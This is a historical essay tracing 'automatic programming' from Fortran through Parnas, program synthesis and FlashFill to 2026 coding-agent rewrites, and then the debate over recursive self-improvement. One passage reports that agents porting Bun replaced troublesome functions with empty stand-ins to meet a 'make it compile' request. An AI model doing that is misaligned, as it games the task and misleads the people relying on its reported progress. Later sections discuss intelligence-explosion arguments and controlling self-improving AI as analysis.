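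If programming and debugging made up between half and three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem, as Backus said they usually did, then cutting them to a quarter of their previous cost would save roughly 40 to 55 per cent of the total. That is hard to reconcile with Hopper's estimate that coding and debugging took only 15 per cent of preparation time. The two figures covered different things, since hers included analysis and the firm's records included the computer time spent on debugging. Fortran may also have taken over part of what Hopper called programming. Backus's group wanted engineers and scientists to write their own programs, and someone who could write a formula and a loop did not need to draw a detailed flow chart for a coder.

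The translator produced an average of about seven machine instructions per Fortran statement, not counting subroutines, at about 100 instructions a minute. A program of 400 statements would therefore have taken nearly half an hour to translate, which was a long time for a 704 to run without a fault. George Ryckman of General Motors, whose remarks appear with the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section* from the 1978 conference, recalled that translating and testing programs of more than 300 or 400 statements was usually too expensive. The second version of Fortran, in 1958, solved this by letting programmers translate a program in separate pieces. When asked at the conference why a sceptical profession had taken up Fortran so quickly, Backus said the reason was mainly economic.

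### Thinking at Teddington

Backus presented these figures in November 1958 at the symposium on the mechanisation of thought processes, held at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington. In the last part of the paper he asked how automatic programming related to the symposium's subject. He used "thinking" in a machine to mean information processing complex enough to produce behaviour that people would call thinking in a person. He then wrote that devising an efficient machine program for a stated task "may be taken to require thinking".

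Fortran's translator devised efficient machine programs for stated tasks. By Backus's own definition, the translator seems to have been thinking, but he did not say so. He wrote that progress in mechanising thought would lead to better translators, and that work on translators would add to the general understanding of complex information processing. Translators would also make it possible to write the very large programs that research on machine thought needed. He mentioned a chess program and a program for proving geometry theorems, both written in Fortran, and reported that some of the people writing such programs felt the task would be virtually impossible in machine code.

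The argument depends on what people thought of the coder's work. Hopper had called it clerical in 1955, and a machine that does clerical work would not be thinking by Backus's definition. Backus could reasonably answer that he was talking about efficient programs. A-2 joined subroutines and sometimes wasted computer time, whereas Fortran's translator had to find shortcuts that had previously taken a skilled person. Even so, he was claiming less than the word "thinking" might suggest, because the task had to be "previously stated", which excluded the analyst's job.

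J. A. N. Lee's 1984 comment in the archive record for Backus's paper also covers the discussion. John McCarthy praised Fortran for handling long algebraic expressions and for translating subroutines separately. Hopper said that people did not understand how systematic Fortran was, and asked Backus to emphasise that it did more than the programmer's "housekeeping". The British computer scientist Christopher Strachey also commented, but Lee does not report what he said. None of the remarks Lee reports is about whether a compiler thinks. Hopper's comes closest, and suggests she ranked Fortran above the "clerical" systems she had described three years earlier.

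### When the words changed

The terms "compiler" and "automatic programming" were both in use for years. They could coexist because "compiler" referred to a type of program and "automatic programming" to the whole activity. In 1955 Hopper treated compilers as one kind of automatic coding, along with interpreters and with generators, which produced programs for particular jobs such as sorting.

The modern sense of "compiler" already existed in 1954. Nofre and colleagues quote an Association for Computing Machinery glossary from that year, which defined a compiling routine as one that translates a program from a pseudo-code, an invented code for programmers' use, into machine code. But speakers at the symposium of May 1954 were still using the word in other ways. Backus found that two of the compilers they described were really primitive assemblers, and that another only produced routines for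 laying out printed results. Laning and Zierler called their system "an interpretive program", although it translated algebraic formulas and Backus later called it the world's first algebraic compiler. The timetable for an MIT summer course that year, preserved in *Digital Computers Advanced Coding Techniques Summer 1954* (1954), included two sessions on the meanings of words used in automatic coding.

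The phrase "automatic programming" stayed in use well after Fortran's first success. Caldwell (1962), in *Automatic Programming Languages for Business and Science*, reviewed a British conference that still had the phrase in its title. The keywords of *Computers Then and Now* (Wilkes, 1967) also include it, next to "compilers", but that is weaker evidence of current use because the lecture was partly a reminiscence. By 1978 Backus was putting the phrase in quotation marks and explaining to younger programmers what it had once meant. It therefore seems to have faded as a description of ordinary compilers between the early 1960s and the late 1970s. People kept applying it to newer systems, and Parnas was still complaining about it in 1985. Nothing in these documents suggests that people stopped using it for Fortran because they found that Fortran did less than they had believed. That fits Parnas's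 view that a system lost the name once it became the normal way to work.

Hopper recalled that in 1944 she and her colleagues were all coders, because the word "programmer" had not yet arrived from England. Fortran cannot have introduced the word, since Hopper was using it by 1952 and Backus by 1954. Asked at the 1978 conference when "programmer" had replaced "coder", Backus said the change happened for the same reason that janitors were now called custodians. Status may well explain the new job title, but it does not explain why the separate job that Hopper described disappeared. The compiler probably contributed to that, since it did most of what a coder had done.

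Backus's group had expected Fortran to make coding almost unnecessary, but the word "coding" survived because it came to include writing Fortran. In the 1954 report, the machine was going to do the coding, and the group contrasted "automatically coded" problems with those that people had "laboriously hand coded". Four years later, in the Teddington paper, Backus wrote of jobs "coded" in Fortran and compared the speed of a "FORTRAN-coded program" with that of a hand-coded one. He still used "machine coding" for the older work.

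## Is automatic programming more than a higher-level language?

As people stopped calling ordinary compilers "automatic programming", researchers began using the term for newer systems. Some people hoped these systems would help produce the software for the American missile shield. Throughout his career, Parnas had heard people hope that they would only have to write a specification and the computer would find a program. In one of the eight essays he sent with his resignation, he argued that such a system would amount to another programming language.

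### Parnas's argument

Parnas used the history of the phrase "automatic programming" to argue that it was a euphemism for a higher-level language. In the oldest paper he knew on the subject, written in the 1940s at the Aberdeen Proving Ground, an American army site, Saul Gorn asked whether automatic programming was feasible. Programmers at the time punched holes in paper tape. With Gorn's system they would write a short code such as CLA, and the computer would punch the right holes. Programmers now call that an assembler. Later the phrase referred to compilers for Fortran, ALGOL and IT, the language of Perlis's simpler compiler. Each time, the programmer entered a specification and the computer produced the program in machine language.

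Parnas also made a more general argument, since a few examples cannot show what future systems will do. If a specification describes an algorithm, a step-by-step method, he wrote that "writing the specification is really writing a program", and there would be no substantial change in what people could do. If it describes only the result, the computer has to find a method, and Parnas thought the program it found would usually be "woefully inefficient".

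Sorting illustrates his worry. "Put these names in an order where none comes before its alphabetical predecessor" describes a result. A computer could satisfy it by trying every order until one fits, but twenty names have about 2.4 quintillion orders, and checking a billion per second could take 77 years. A programmer who writes "swap any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeat until there are none" supplies a method that finishes almost at once.

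In both cases, Parnas assumed that a person had already decided what counted as a correct program. Fortran's translator made many choices about registers and the order of operations, but none of them was supposed to change the answer. Whether his argument applies to later systems depends largely on whether this assumption holds for them.

### Reformatting a list of names

Suppose somebody wants to change a list of names from the form "Grace Hopper" to "Hopper, Grace". In a conventional language, the programmer writes out the steps: find the space, copy what follows it, add a comma and a space, then copy what came before the original space.

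Deductive synthesis starts from a logical statement instead and extracts the program from a proof. *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* (Barstow, 1984) traces the approach to research in the late 1960s and lists Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger among those continuing it. For the names, the person would state that for every text made up of a first part, a space and a last part, there exists an output made up of the last part, a comma, a space and the first part. The system then has to prove this by showing how to construct the output.

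It can do so by looking at one character at a time. If the character is a space, the first part has ended and everything after it is the last part. Otherwise the character belongs to the first part, and the same reasoning applies to the remaining text. The two cases become an "if", and the repeated reasoning becomes a loop. The resulting program scans efficiently for the space, although the person never mentioned scanning.

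So a specification without an algorithm need not lead to a slow program. But the person still had to specify exactly which outputs were correct in a formal notation, so it seems fair to call that notation a very high-level language. Proofs also became much harder to find as programs grew. Parnas noted that the theorem provers of 1985 could handle only programs several orders of magnitude smaller than the missile software.

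Barstow, who worked for the oil-services company Schlumberger, thought that most people would rather describe a problem in the terms of their own field. His group built a system called φ0 for specialists who inferred the composition of underground rock from measurements taken in oil wells. The specialist entered equations relating the measurements to the rock, without specifying the order of calculation, and φ0 rearranged them into a program. One set had four equations and six unknowns, so φ0 could turn it into a program for finding any four of the unknowns from the other two.

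Writing a test program by hand took these specialists hours or days, while φ0 took seconds or minutes, but few people used it. It could not handle conditions or sequences of steps, which the specialists often needed. Barstow's colleagues examined the company's existing programs and found that only about a quarter of the calculating code applied the main equations. The rest dealt with special situations, such as a result implying that the spaces in a rock were more than 100 per cent full of water. Barstow concluded that the hard part was knowing about oil wells, and that finding an algorithm was comparatively easy.

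Names have special cases too. The program extracted from the proof does nothing useful with "John von Neumann", which has two spaces, or "Plato", which has none. Somebody who knows about names has to decide how to handle these cases, and Barstow wanted to put that sort of knowledge into the system.

Commercial products avoided the problem by doing less. In the 1980s vendors sold program generators and "fourth-generation languages", which let people describe a report, a data-entry screen or a database query without writing every step. With the query language SQL, a user can ask for each last name, a comma and the first name, sorted by last name, and the database system determines how to find and sort them. This works well if the database already stores the two names separately, but otherwise the user has to specify how to split them, which is ordinary programming.

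Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, describe screen painters, which let a user draw a data-entry screen and then generated the code behind it. They also recall that people had welcomed spreadsheets as a way to get work done without programmers or programming. Spreadsheets did let people get results by themselves, but maintaining a complicated one was much like maintaining a program. Parnas's description fits these products.

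The description of automatic programming as a higher-level language fits less well when the person supplies examples. In genetic programming, the person provides some solved examples, a way of scoring attempts, and building blocks such as "find a space" and "join two texts". The computer generates random programs, scores them, keeps the best, and changes or combines them to make the next generation. One program might produce "Hopper" and another ", Grace", and joining them would give the right answer, "Hopper, Grace". The person never states a rule, and the winning program may follow a strange one that happens to work on all the examples.

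FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, needs much less from the user. When someone types "Hopper, Grace" next to "Grace Hopper", FlashFill searches a small language of text operations for programs that would produce it. Many programs would, including one that puts the second word before the first, one that puts the last word before the first, and one that prints "Hopper, Grace" every time. FlashFill ranks the candidates, preferring those likely to work on other rows, and fills in the column. For "John von Neumann", the second-word program gives "von, John" and the last-word program gives "Neumann, John". Both programs fit the user's example, so the result depends on the ranking unless the user notices and corrects a row.

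An older kind of programming by example left less to the machine. Halbert built a system, described in *Programming by Example* (1984), that recorded a user's actions and could repeat them. The user supplied the steps by carrying them out, so Parnas could still have called it programming. A FlashFill user supplies neither the steps nor a complete description of the result.

### From requests to agents

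Rich and Waters thought every request from an ordinary user would leave things out. They mocked what they called the "cocktail party" description of automatic programming, in which a user writes a brief requirement and an all-purpose system returns an efficient program. A user describing a withdrawal from a cash machine might say that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, chooses an account and takes the money. That description omits what the screens look like, how the bank protects the passwords from its own staff, and what happens if the line to the central computer fails halfway through. A complete requirement would have to cover every possible error, and they saw no practical limit to what it might need to include.

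They concluded that an automatic programming system would have to make a "good-faith effort", filling the gaps with reasonable assumptions and explaining them to the user. To write software for a bank, it would need to know as much about banking as a human programmer working there. They saw no sign that AI could soon do this in every field, and regarded conversation in English as far beyond it. Researchers therefore had to settle for a system that served programmers instead of ordinary users, covered one narrow field, or only assisted. Their own project at MIT, the Programmer's Apprentice, was an assistant. Lenat's *Synthesis of Large Programs from Specific Dialogues* had explored the conversational approach in a preliminary study, in which a program tens of pages long took several hours of dialogue with the user.

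Language models, which learn from a large body of text to predict what comes next, made it practical to request programs in English. In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a model trained on code, which powered GitHub's programming assistant Copilot. A programmer could type a comment asking for "Grace Hopper" to become "Hopper, Grace", and the model would suggest code to do it, which the programmer then had to check. Lyu, Ray, Roychoudhury and colleagues (2024) apply the old phrase to these systems in the title of their paper, *Automatic Programming: Large Language Models and Beyond*, as Parnas would have expected. They write that code generated from natural language had never before been in wide use. They worry about its correctness and security, and suggest using other programs to repair it automatically.

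A coding agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can do some of this checking itself. It edits files, runs the compiler and tests, receives the error messages, and edits again. Given the list of names, it could find "von Neumann" and "Plato", choose a rule for each, write tests, and correct its first attempt.

| System | What the person supplies for the names | What the machine works out |
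|---|---|---|
| Conventional language | The steps | Machine instructions |
| Deductive synthesis | An exact statement of the result | The steps |
| SQL | The layout, with first and last names already separate | How to find and sort the names |
| Genetic programming | Solved cases, a score and building blocks | The rule and the steps |
| FlashFill | One or two solved cases | The rule and the steps |
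| Coding agent | A request and the list | The rule, the steps and, if nobody supplies them, the tests |

### Two rewrites in 2026

Bun is a popular set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers have to manage much of a program's memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so caused leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used an unreleased Anthropic model to translate 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days that May. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, so he was writing about his employer's product.

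He first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and saved the conclusions in a porting guide. The model also examined the program's data structures to work out how long each piece of memory had to last, which must be explicit in Rust but was often implicit in the Zig version. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The reviewing copies received only the new code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

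The first complete version did not work at all. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors. They then repaired failures in Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, until every test passed on all six platforms. In 1957, by contrast, the Westinghouse staff had to add the missing comma themselves after Fortran's translator reported it.

When Sumner asked the agents to get everything to compile, they replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which met the request without making those functions work. He changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this. The finished port also introduced 19 known bugs, which have since been fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages, a check with a step inside it. Zig always ran the step, but Rust removed the whole check from the released version, so the step no longer happened. The model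 had kept the line's appearance but changed its meaning, which a correct Zig-to-Rust compiler would not have done.

The port used about $165,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year, and said the company would never have spent that time. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun. The programmer Simon Willison checked his copy to see whether the new version was in use, and found the names of 563 Rust files inside.

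GitHub used Copilot to rebuild the software that runs Copilot's own agents, moving it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that this took about fourteen and a half weeks and $120,000 of model use. Stephen Toub, the engineer in charge, estimated that it would previously have taken "a whole team of developers a year or two" (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). Toub replaced the old software piece by piece in 128 sets of changes, running the existing tests throughout. For one component, 15 agent sessions worked on separate copies of the code.

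GitHub's advertisement credited "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed changes and built the connections to other software. But nobody read all 800,000 lines. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, described Copilot's agent more modestly in its own .NET project, saying that engineers were "adding a new tool" and kept full responsibility for what they released. In ten months the agent proposed 878 sets of changes to the main .NET code, and the engineers accepted 535. The same family of products could therefore be called a team or a tool, depending partly on whether the company was advertising it or reassuring the people who relied on .NET.

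### Is a prompt a program?

Both rewrites resemble compilation more than the headlines suggested. The agents started with a complete working program to copy and a large set of tests to catch their mistakes, not a brief request for a JavaScript toolkit or a coding assistant. Modern Descartes' 2026 essay *What's in a codebase?* calls a product's code its most faithful specification, because the code is what users actually deal with. By that standard, Sumner's agents received an extremely detailed specification that people had spent years writing.

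Sumner also treated his instructions much as a Fortran programmer treated Fortran. When the Rust was wrong, he usually changed the process that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. In *I shipped Rust I can't write Rust*, Danjou describes releasing a program in a language he could not write. Fortran's users had been doing the same with machine code since 1957. His team had still decided what the program was for and why it should be in Rust. Rich and Waters similarly argued that people would have to craft, debug and maintain whatever they gave to an automatic programming system, whether or not anyone called it a program. A user who cares how the system handles "von Neumann" eventually has to specify it, and a long enough list of such instructions begins to look like a program in English.

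Fortran programmers, however, kept their Fortran and could always produce the machine code from it again, whereas Sumner's team keeps the Rust that his prompts produced. Running the prompts again would almost certainly produce a different program, and anyone who wants to know exactly what Bun does has to read its code.

An example from Rich and Waters gives a better reason to distinguish prompts from programs. A manager writes a short, vague note asking for an accounting system. An accountant turns it into detailed requirements, an analyst turns those into a specification, and a programmer writes the code. Nobody would say that the manager had written a program in a very high-level language. If a coding agent receives the same note and does the work of the accountant, analyst and programmer, it is hard to see why the note should now count as a program. The agent has to decide what the system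 will do as well as how to do it, and a different decision would give the company different accounts.

Prompts vary a great deal, though. Sumner's porting guide was close to a set of translation rules, while the manager's note leaves nearly everything open. An agent's ability to test its work also does not settle whether it is doing more than a compiler. Bun's agents worked towards tests that people had already chosen, and Sumner checked that the tests were really running. An agent that writes its own tests for the manager's note also decides what counts as success, which is much further from anything a compiler does.

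### Which premise fails

Parnas's history of the phrase "automatic programming" holds up, and so does his point that anyone who describes an algorithm has written a program. The Bun port fits this point because people had already written Bun. His prediction that this kind of automation would bring no substantial change has held up less well. Sumner started with a complete algorithm, but translating it without the agents would have been so expensive that nobody would have tried.

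His warning about inefficiency was too general. SQL and φ0 both produced usable programs from descriptions that left out the method, though neither had to meet the deadlines of a missile shield. Sumner measured the new Bun as 2 to 5 per cent faster than the old one, but the 2026 rewrites are poor evidence on this point because the agents had an efficient program to copy.

The premise that a person specifies the result and the machine only has to produce it is clearly false. It was already false of genetic programming and FlashFill on small tasks, where a few examples did not determine the rule and the machine had to choose one. Codex filled similar gaps in short requests on almost any subject, with a programmer checking each answer. Agents can now do this for much larger pieces of work, although the two big rewrites tested that ability far less than a new product would. For these systems,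 "a higher-level language" describes some of what people type but leaves out the decisions that the machine makes for them.

Parnas's objection to the missile shield itself does not depend on that premise. He wrote that nobody had the information to write a specification they could trust, because the software would have to tell warheads from decoys whose characteristics were unknown. A language model can make a sensible guess about how to file "John von Neumann" because librarians have filed such names for centuries, but it has no comparable record of decoys that an enemy has not yet revealed.

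## Programs that change or improve themselves

Anthropic's coding agent runs on Bun, so when Sumner's agents translated Bun into Rust, they were rewriting software that such agents depend on. This is self-programming in the loose sense of a machine producing programs. In the strict sense, a self-programming machine changes the program that governs its own behaviour. The port didn't do this, because it left the model unchanged. The strict sense covers very different techniques, some nearly as old as the electronic computer.

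### Instructions that change as they run

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions and data as numbers in the same memory, so a program can do arithmetic on its own instructions. Programmers did this routinely in the late 1940s and early 1950s, because most early machines lacked the index registers that the IBM 704 used to step through memory.

Suppose a program had to add up 100 numbers, stored at addresses 500 to 599. The programmer could write 100 instructions, starting with "add the number at address 500". It was much shorter to write only that first instruction, follow it with another that added 1 to the address in it, and repeat the pair. The next time round, the first instruction would mean "add the number at address 501". By the end, the program in memory differed from the one the programmer had loaded, and something had to restore the original address before anyone could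 use the program again.

The programmer had planned every change the program made to itself, so the program got no better at anything. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) ranks self-modification lowest of three levels, below self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Its examples are more recent, such as viruses that rewrite their code to hide from detection software but still do the same thing.

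### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler is also a program, so programmers can write it in the language it translates and then have it translate itself. They need another compiler to produce the first working version.

An optimising compiler looks for ways to make its output run faster. In this example, programmers write the source code for one and turn it into machine code with a plain compiler, which does no optimising. The result is version A. They then use version A to compile the same source code again, and repeat this with each new version. The times in this example are invented.

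| Version | What produced it | Time it takes to compile the source code |
|---|---|---|
| A | The plain compiler | 60 minutes |
| B | Version A | 30 minutes |
| C | Version B | 30 minutes |

Version A is slow because the plain compiler produced clumsy machine code. But A still carries out every optimisation written into its source code, so its output, B, is fast. B carries out the same optimisations, only faster. Given the same source code, it produces the same output, so C is a copy of B. Compiler writers use this as a check, since a difference between B and C usually indicates a bug.

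Compiling version A of the compiler with itself produced version B, which compiles twice as fast but is no better at optimising. The next gain requires a person to think of a new optimisation.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a possible exception in a 2008 post, *recursion magic*. Some compilers might search for shortcuts until they run out of time, so a faster version would find more. If the first round made the compiler 20 per cent faster, the extra speed might add 4 percentage points in the second round and 0.8 in the third. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so the total never passes 25 per cent. Yampolskiy expects something similar, with perhaps 20 per cent from the first round, 3 per cent from the second and soon none, though neither set of figures was measured.

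If each gain leads to another k times as large, a first gain of g produces a total gain of g/(1 − k) when k is below 1. When k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky borrowed the letter k from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron releases. A chain reaction dies out if k is 0.9994 but grows if k is 1.0006.

### Samuel's checkers player

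The checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote for the IBM 704 changed because of what happened when people used it, unlike any compiler of the 1950s. Samuel said in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that its behaviour would count as learning in a person or an animal. Backus had defined machine "thinking" in much the same way at Teddington the year before.

The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. Each score was a sum of measurements, such as the lead in pieces, each multiplied by a weight. The program assumed that its opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program, and it picked the move with the best resulting score.

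The program could improve by saving positions along with their scores. Each saved score already took account of three further moves, so when another three-move search ended at that position, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It could save the new score too, and later get to nine. The program could also improve by playing against a copy of itself. It compared its immediate score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer.

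After eight or ten hours of play, Samuel's checkers program could beat him. This stretches Lovelace's phrase "whatever we know how to order it to perform", because Samuel did not know the right weights and could only order the machine to look for them. He later reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that a much improved program still could not outplay checkers masters.

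Samuel decided what counted as playing well. He gave a piece advantage a positive sign, so that having more pieces than the opponent counted as good. He wrote that if the sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would keep getting better at it. He described the sign as "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task".

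The saved scores are a small example of one gain helping to produce the next. But they deepened the search by the same three moves each time, and only for positions that came up again. The learning procedure stayed as Samuel had written it. He hoped such procedures would "eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort", much as Backus's group had hoped Fortran would eliminate coding.

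### EURISKO and its rules about rules

Douglas Lenat wanted a program that could also change how it searched. His earlier program, AM, had discovered mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code, and in *EURISKO* (1983) he called it in essence "an automatic programming system". He thought AM had stalled because it could not find new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the new subjects it reached. He designed its successor, EURISKO, to discover heuristics as well as concepts.

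EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so one heuristic could operate on another. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases, and from experience EURISKO developed a variant, which was to look at nearly extreme cases.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. EURISKO then simulated battles between fleets, worked out how the winner differed from the loser, and turned the differences into design rules. Most human players brought about twenty large ships with enormous guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981 and won again in 1982, under new rules, with a very different fleet.

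Lenat acknowledged that most of what EURISKO had discovered concerned loopholes in the rules and had no bearing on real naval design. For example, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each a crew of 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

Lenat openly acknowledged his own part in EURISKO's win. The program ran for 1,300 hours, and about every twelve hours he reviewed its work, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and EURISKO 40, a split based only on his impression, and said that neither could have won alone.

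EURISKO could change its heuristics and, occasionally, the heuristics that changed other heuristics. Lenat also let the program alter the code that controlled what it did next, but this "always resulted in bugs". In mathematics, the program produced 11 valuable new heuristics in about 500 hours of running, but none was both powerful and specific to the subject.

People who agree about what EURISKO did still disagree about whether to call it recursively self-improving. Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, who edited an online encyclopedia entry on EURISKO, describe it as one of the first such systems. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that no working software of that kind was known to exist. Yudkowsky took an intermediate view in *recursion magic*. He thought EURISKO was in one sense more recursive than anything before it, but that its improvements did not lead to enough new ones, and it "ran out of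 steam".

### From Good to Yudkowsky

Researchers proposed self-improvement as one of the topics for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field. According to *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), attempts to build a system that could improve itself indefinitely failed over the next half century, and some people called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy".

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, made the best-known argument about self-improving machines in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *What "RSI" means and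 why some fear it* (Scribner, 2026) includes this condition.

In Good's argument, the machine designs another machine, as an engineer would, so it doesn't need to alter itself. His conclusion also doesn't follow from his premises alone. Suppose the machine designs a successor 1 per cent better, which designs one a further 0.1 per cent better, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches 1.2 per cent. Yampolskiy notes that the philosopher David Chalmers, in a later version of the argument, assumed that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. Without a similar assumption, there may be no intelligence explosion.

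Yudkowsky popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement". In a paper from about 2002, he defined a "seed AI" as one designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, explained how this differs from ordinary problem solving. An AI asked to write a chess program uses its existing abilities, which stay the same. If it is asked for a better way to store and retrieve memories, and its own memory uses the old method, it can switch to the new one and tackle the next problem with a better mind.

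Some people told him that humanity was already improving itself in this way, through farming and science. He replied that inventing agriculture was different from "directly rewriting your own source code", and that a narrow term was useful for distinguishing the two. The complaint that people use the phrase too loosely therefore dates back to at least 2008.

Eliezer Yudkowsky compared recursion to reinvesting interest. A saver who spends the interest on a bond gets the same amount every year, so the total received is y = mt. If the saver uses the interest to buy more bonds, dy/dt = my and the total grows exponentially. In the 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he compared a self-compiling compiler to somebody who buys one bond and stops.

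In the same post, Yudkowsky proposed a test. Chip engineers use computers, so in a sense chips already help to design better chips. He asked what would happen if the engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, and guessed that computing power might take nineteen months to double instead of eighteen. Then he imagined engineers who were themselves software running on the chips. The first doubling would take eighteen months, the second nine and the third four and a half, so mathematically there would be infinitely many doublings within three years. He did not think this would happen, and physics would forbid it, but the example showed how much stronger a feedback loop could be than the one at a chip company.

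In the comments on these posts, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that the word "recursive" helped. He asked why people should reserve it for changes to a mind, when many inventions make further inventions easier. He also pointed out that factors can encourage one another in a loop without producing accelerating growth. Yudkowsky agreed with this second point and gave the compiler as an example.

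### The argument over the phrase in 2026

OpenAI was writing about recursive self-improvement by December 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) mentions. The phrase took off on social media the following June, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, after Anthropic published an essay about how much of its own work AI was doing. Willison defines it on his blog as "when AI systems help train their successors", and remarked of OpenAI's enthusiasm, "I think it's their new AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an older and equally disputed name for what these companies are trying to build.)

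By 2026, AI companies did not agree on what "recursive self-improvement" meant. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some of them count any feedback from AI that helps to improve a model, while others require full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Fortune that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Yampolskiy had discussed a similar case in 2015, in which human scientists used steadily better software to build better AI. He called this "indirect" recursive improvement, and doubted that it was self-improvement at all as long as the scientists themselves stayed the same.

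The software consultant Matt Heusser thinks the looser use of "recursive self-improvement" is dishonest. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Heusser (2026) writes that the phrase used to mean an AI inventing better algorithms for itself, and that people now use it for a language model that gathers data, chooses settings and trains another model. He calls it "a very fancy lie" to let an audience hear the grand meaning while privately relying on the modest one. He also expects the modest version to disappoint, because each new model costs more for a smaller improvement, and models trained on the output of other models may get worse with each generation.

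Heusser is right that the two processes differ, because a model that trains a successor does not rewrite its own source code and may not change at all. But training a successor is closer to what Good described than Yudkowsky's version is, so it is hardly a new meaning for the general idea. Heusser also compares one theorist in about 2002 with different people in 2026. This shows that the phrase has more than one meaning, but it is weak evidence that any particular company has changed what it means by the phrase.

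In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is supposed to be. Language models have improved fastest at tasks such as coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers automatically. Salvaggio argues that an improvement loop is only as good as whatever replaces human judgement at each step, and that skill at checkable tasks does not provide the other judgement the loop needs. He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from papers submitted to a conference but not yet published, and the researchers who had written those papers graded the results. The agents could build and run experiments, but they did badly at choosing hypotheses and recognising when to start again.

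Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, accepts that they are improving themselves but not that this improvement will keep accelerating. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, he gives three conditions for recursive self-improvement: models can keep producing better models, each improvement is bigger than the last, and friction doesn't gradually slow the process. He expects enough friction that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

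Much of this friction comes from people and organisations. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four agents, but few researchers could think of useful work for 300. Agents built on the same model tend to produce the same ideas, and somebody still has to decide who gets the computers. Lambert adds that automated research works best when it has a single number to improve, whereas good researchers have to make many methods work together.

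The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is trying to make the term "recursive self-improvement" usable for policy through its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. It defines the term as a process in which an AI system improves its own design, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first in a series for the initiative, is about how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development. The institute's definition is a starting point, because a model that only speeds up one round of development would not meet it. But the institute says nobody agrees on which signs should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

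### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the essay that spread the phrase, defines it strictly as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in the essay that "We are not there yet" and that such a system was not inevitable. Heusser's charge of equivocation does not fit this essay well, since it states its definition at the start and says that Anthropic's models do not meet it.

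Favaro and Clark write that people at Anthropic still supply the goal but no longer have to supply the method. In one project, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers scored the results on a scale from 0, for the weak model's own performance, to 100, for a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people reached 23 in about a week. The agents reached 97, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

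The essay also responds to the objection that choosing problems is the part of research that matters. It argues that new ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher will be able to direct far more work. The essay adds that "research taste" may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire.

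Their evidence for this last suggestion is thin. They found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the work, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. These results suggest that the models were getting better at noticing certain mistakes, but they don't show that the models had better judgement than the researchers.

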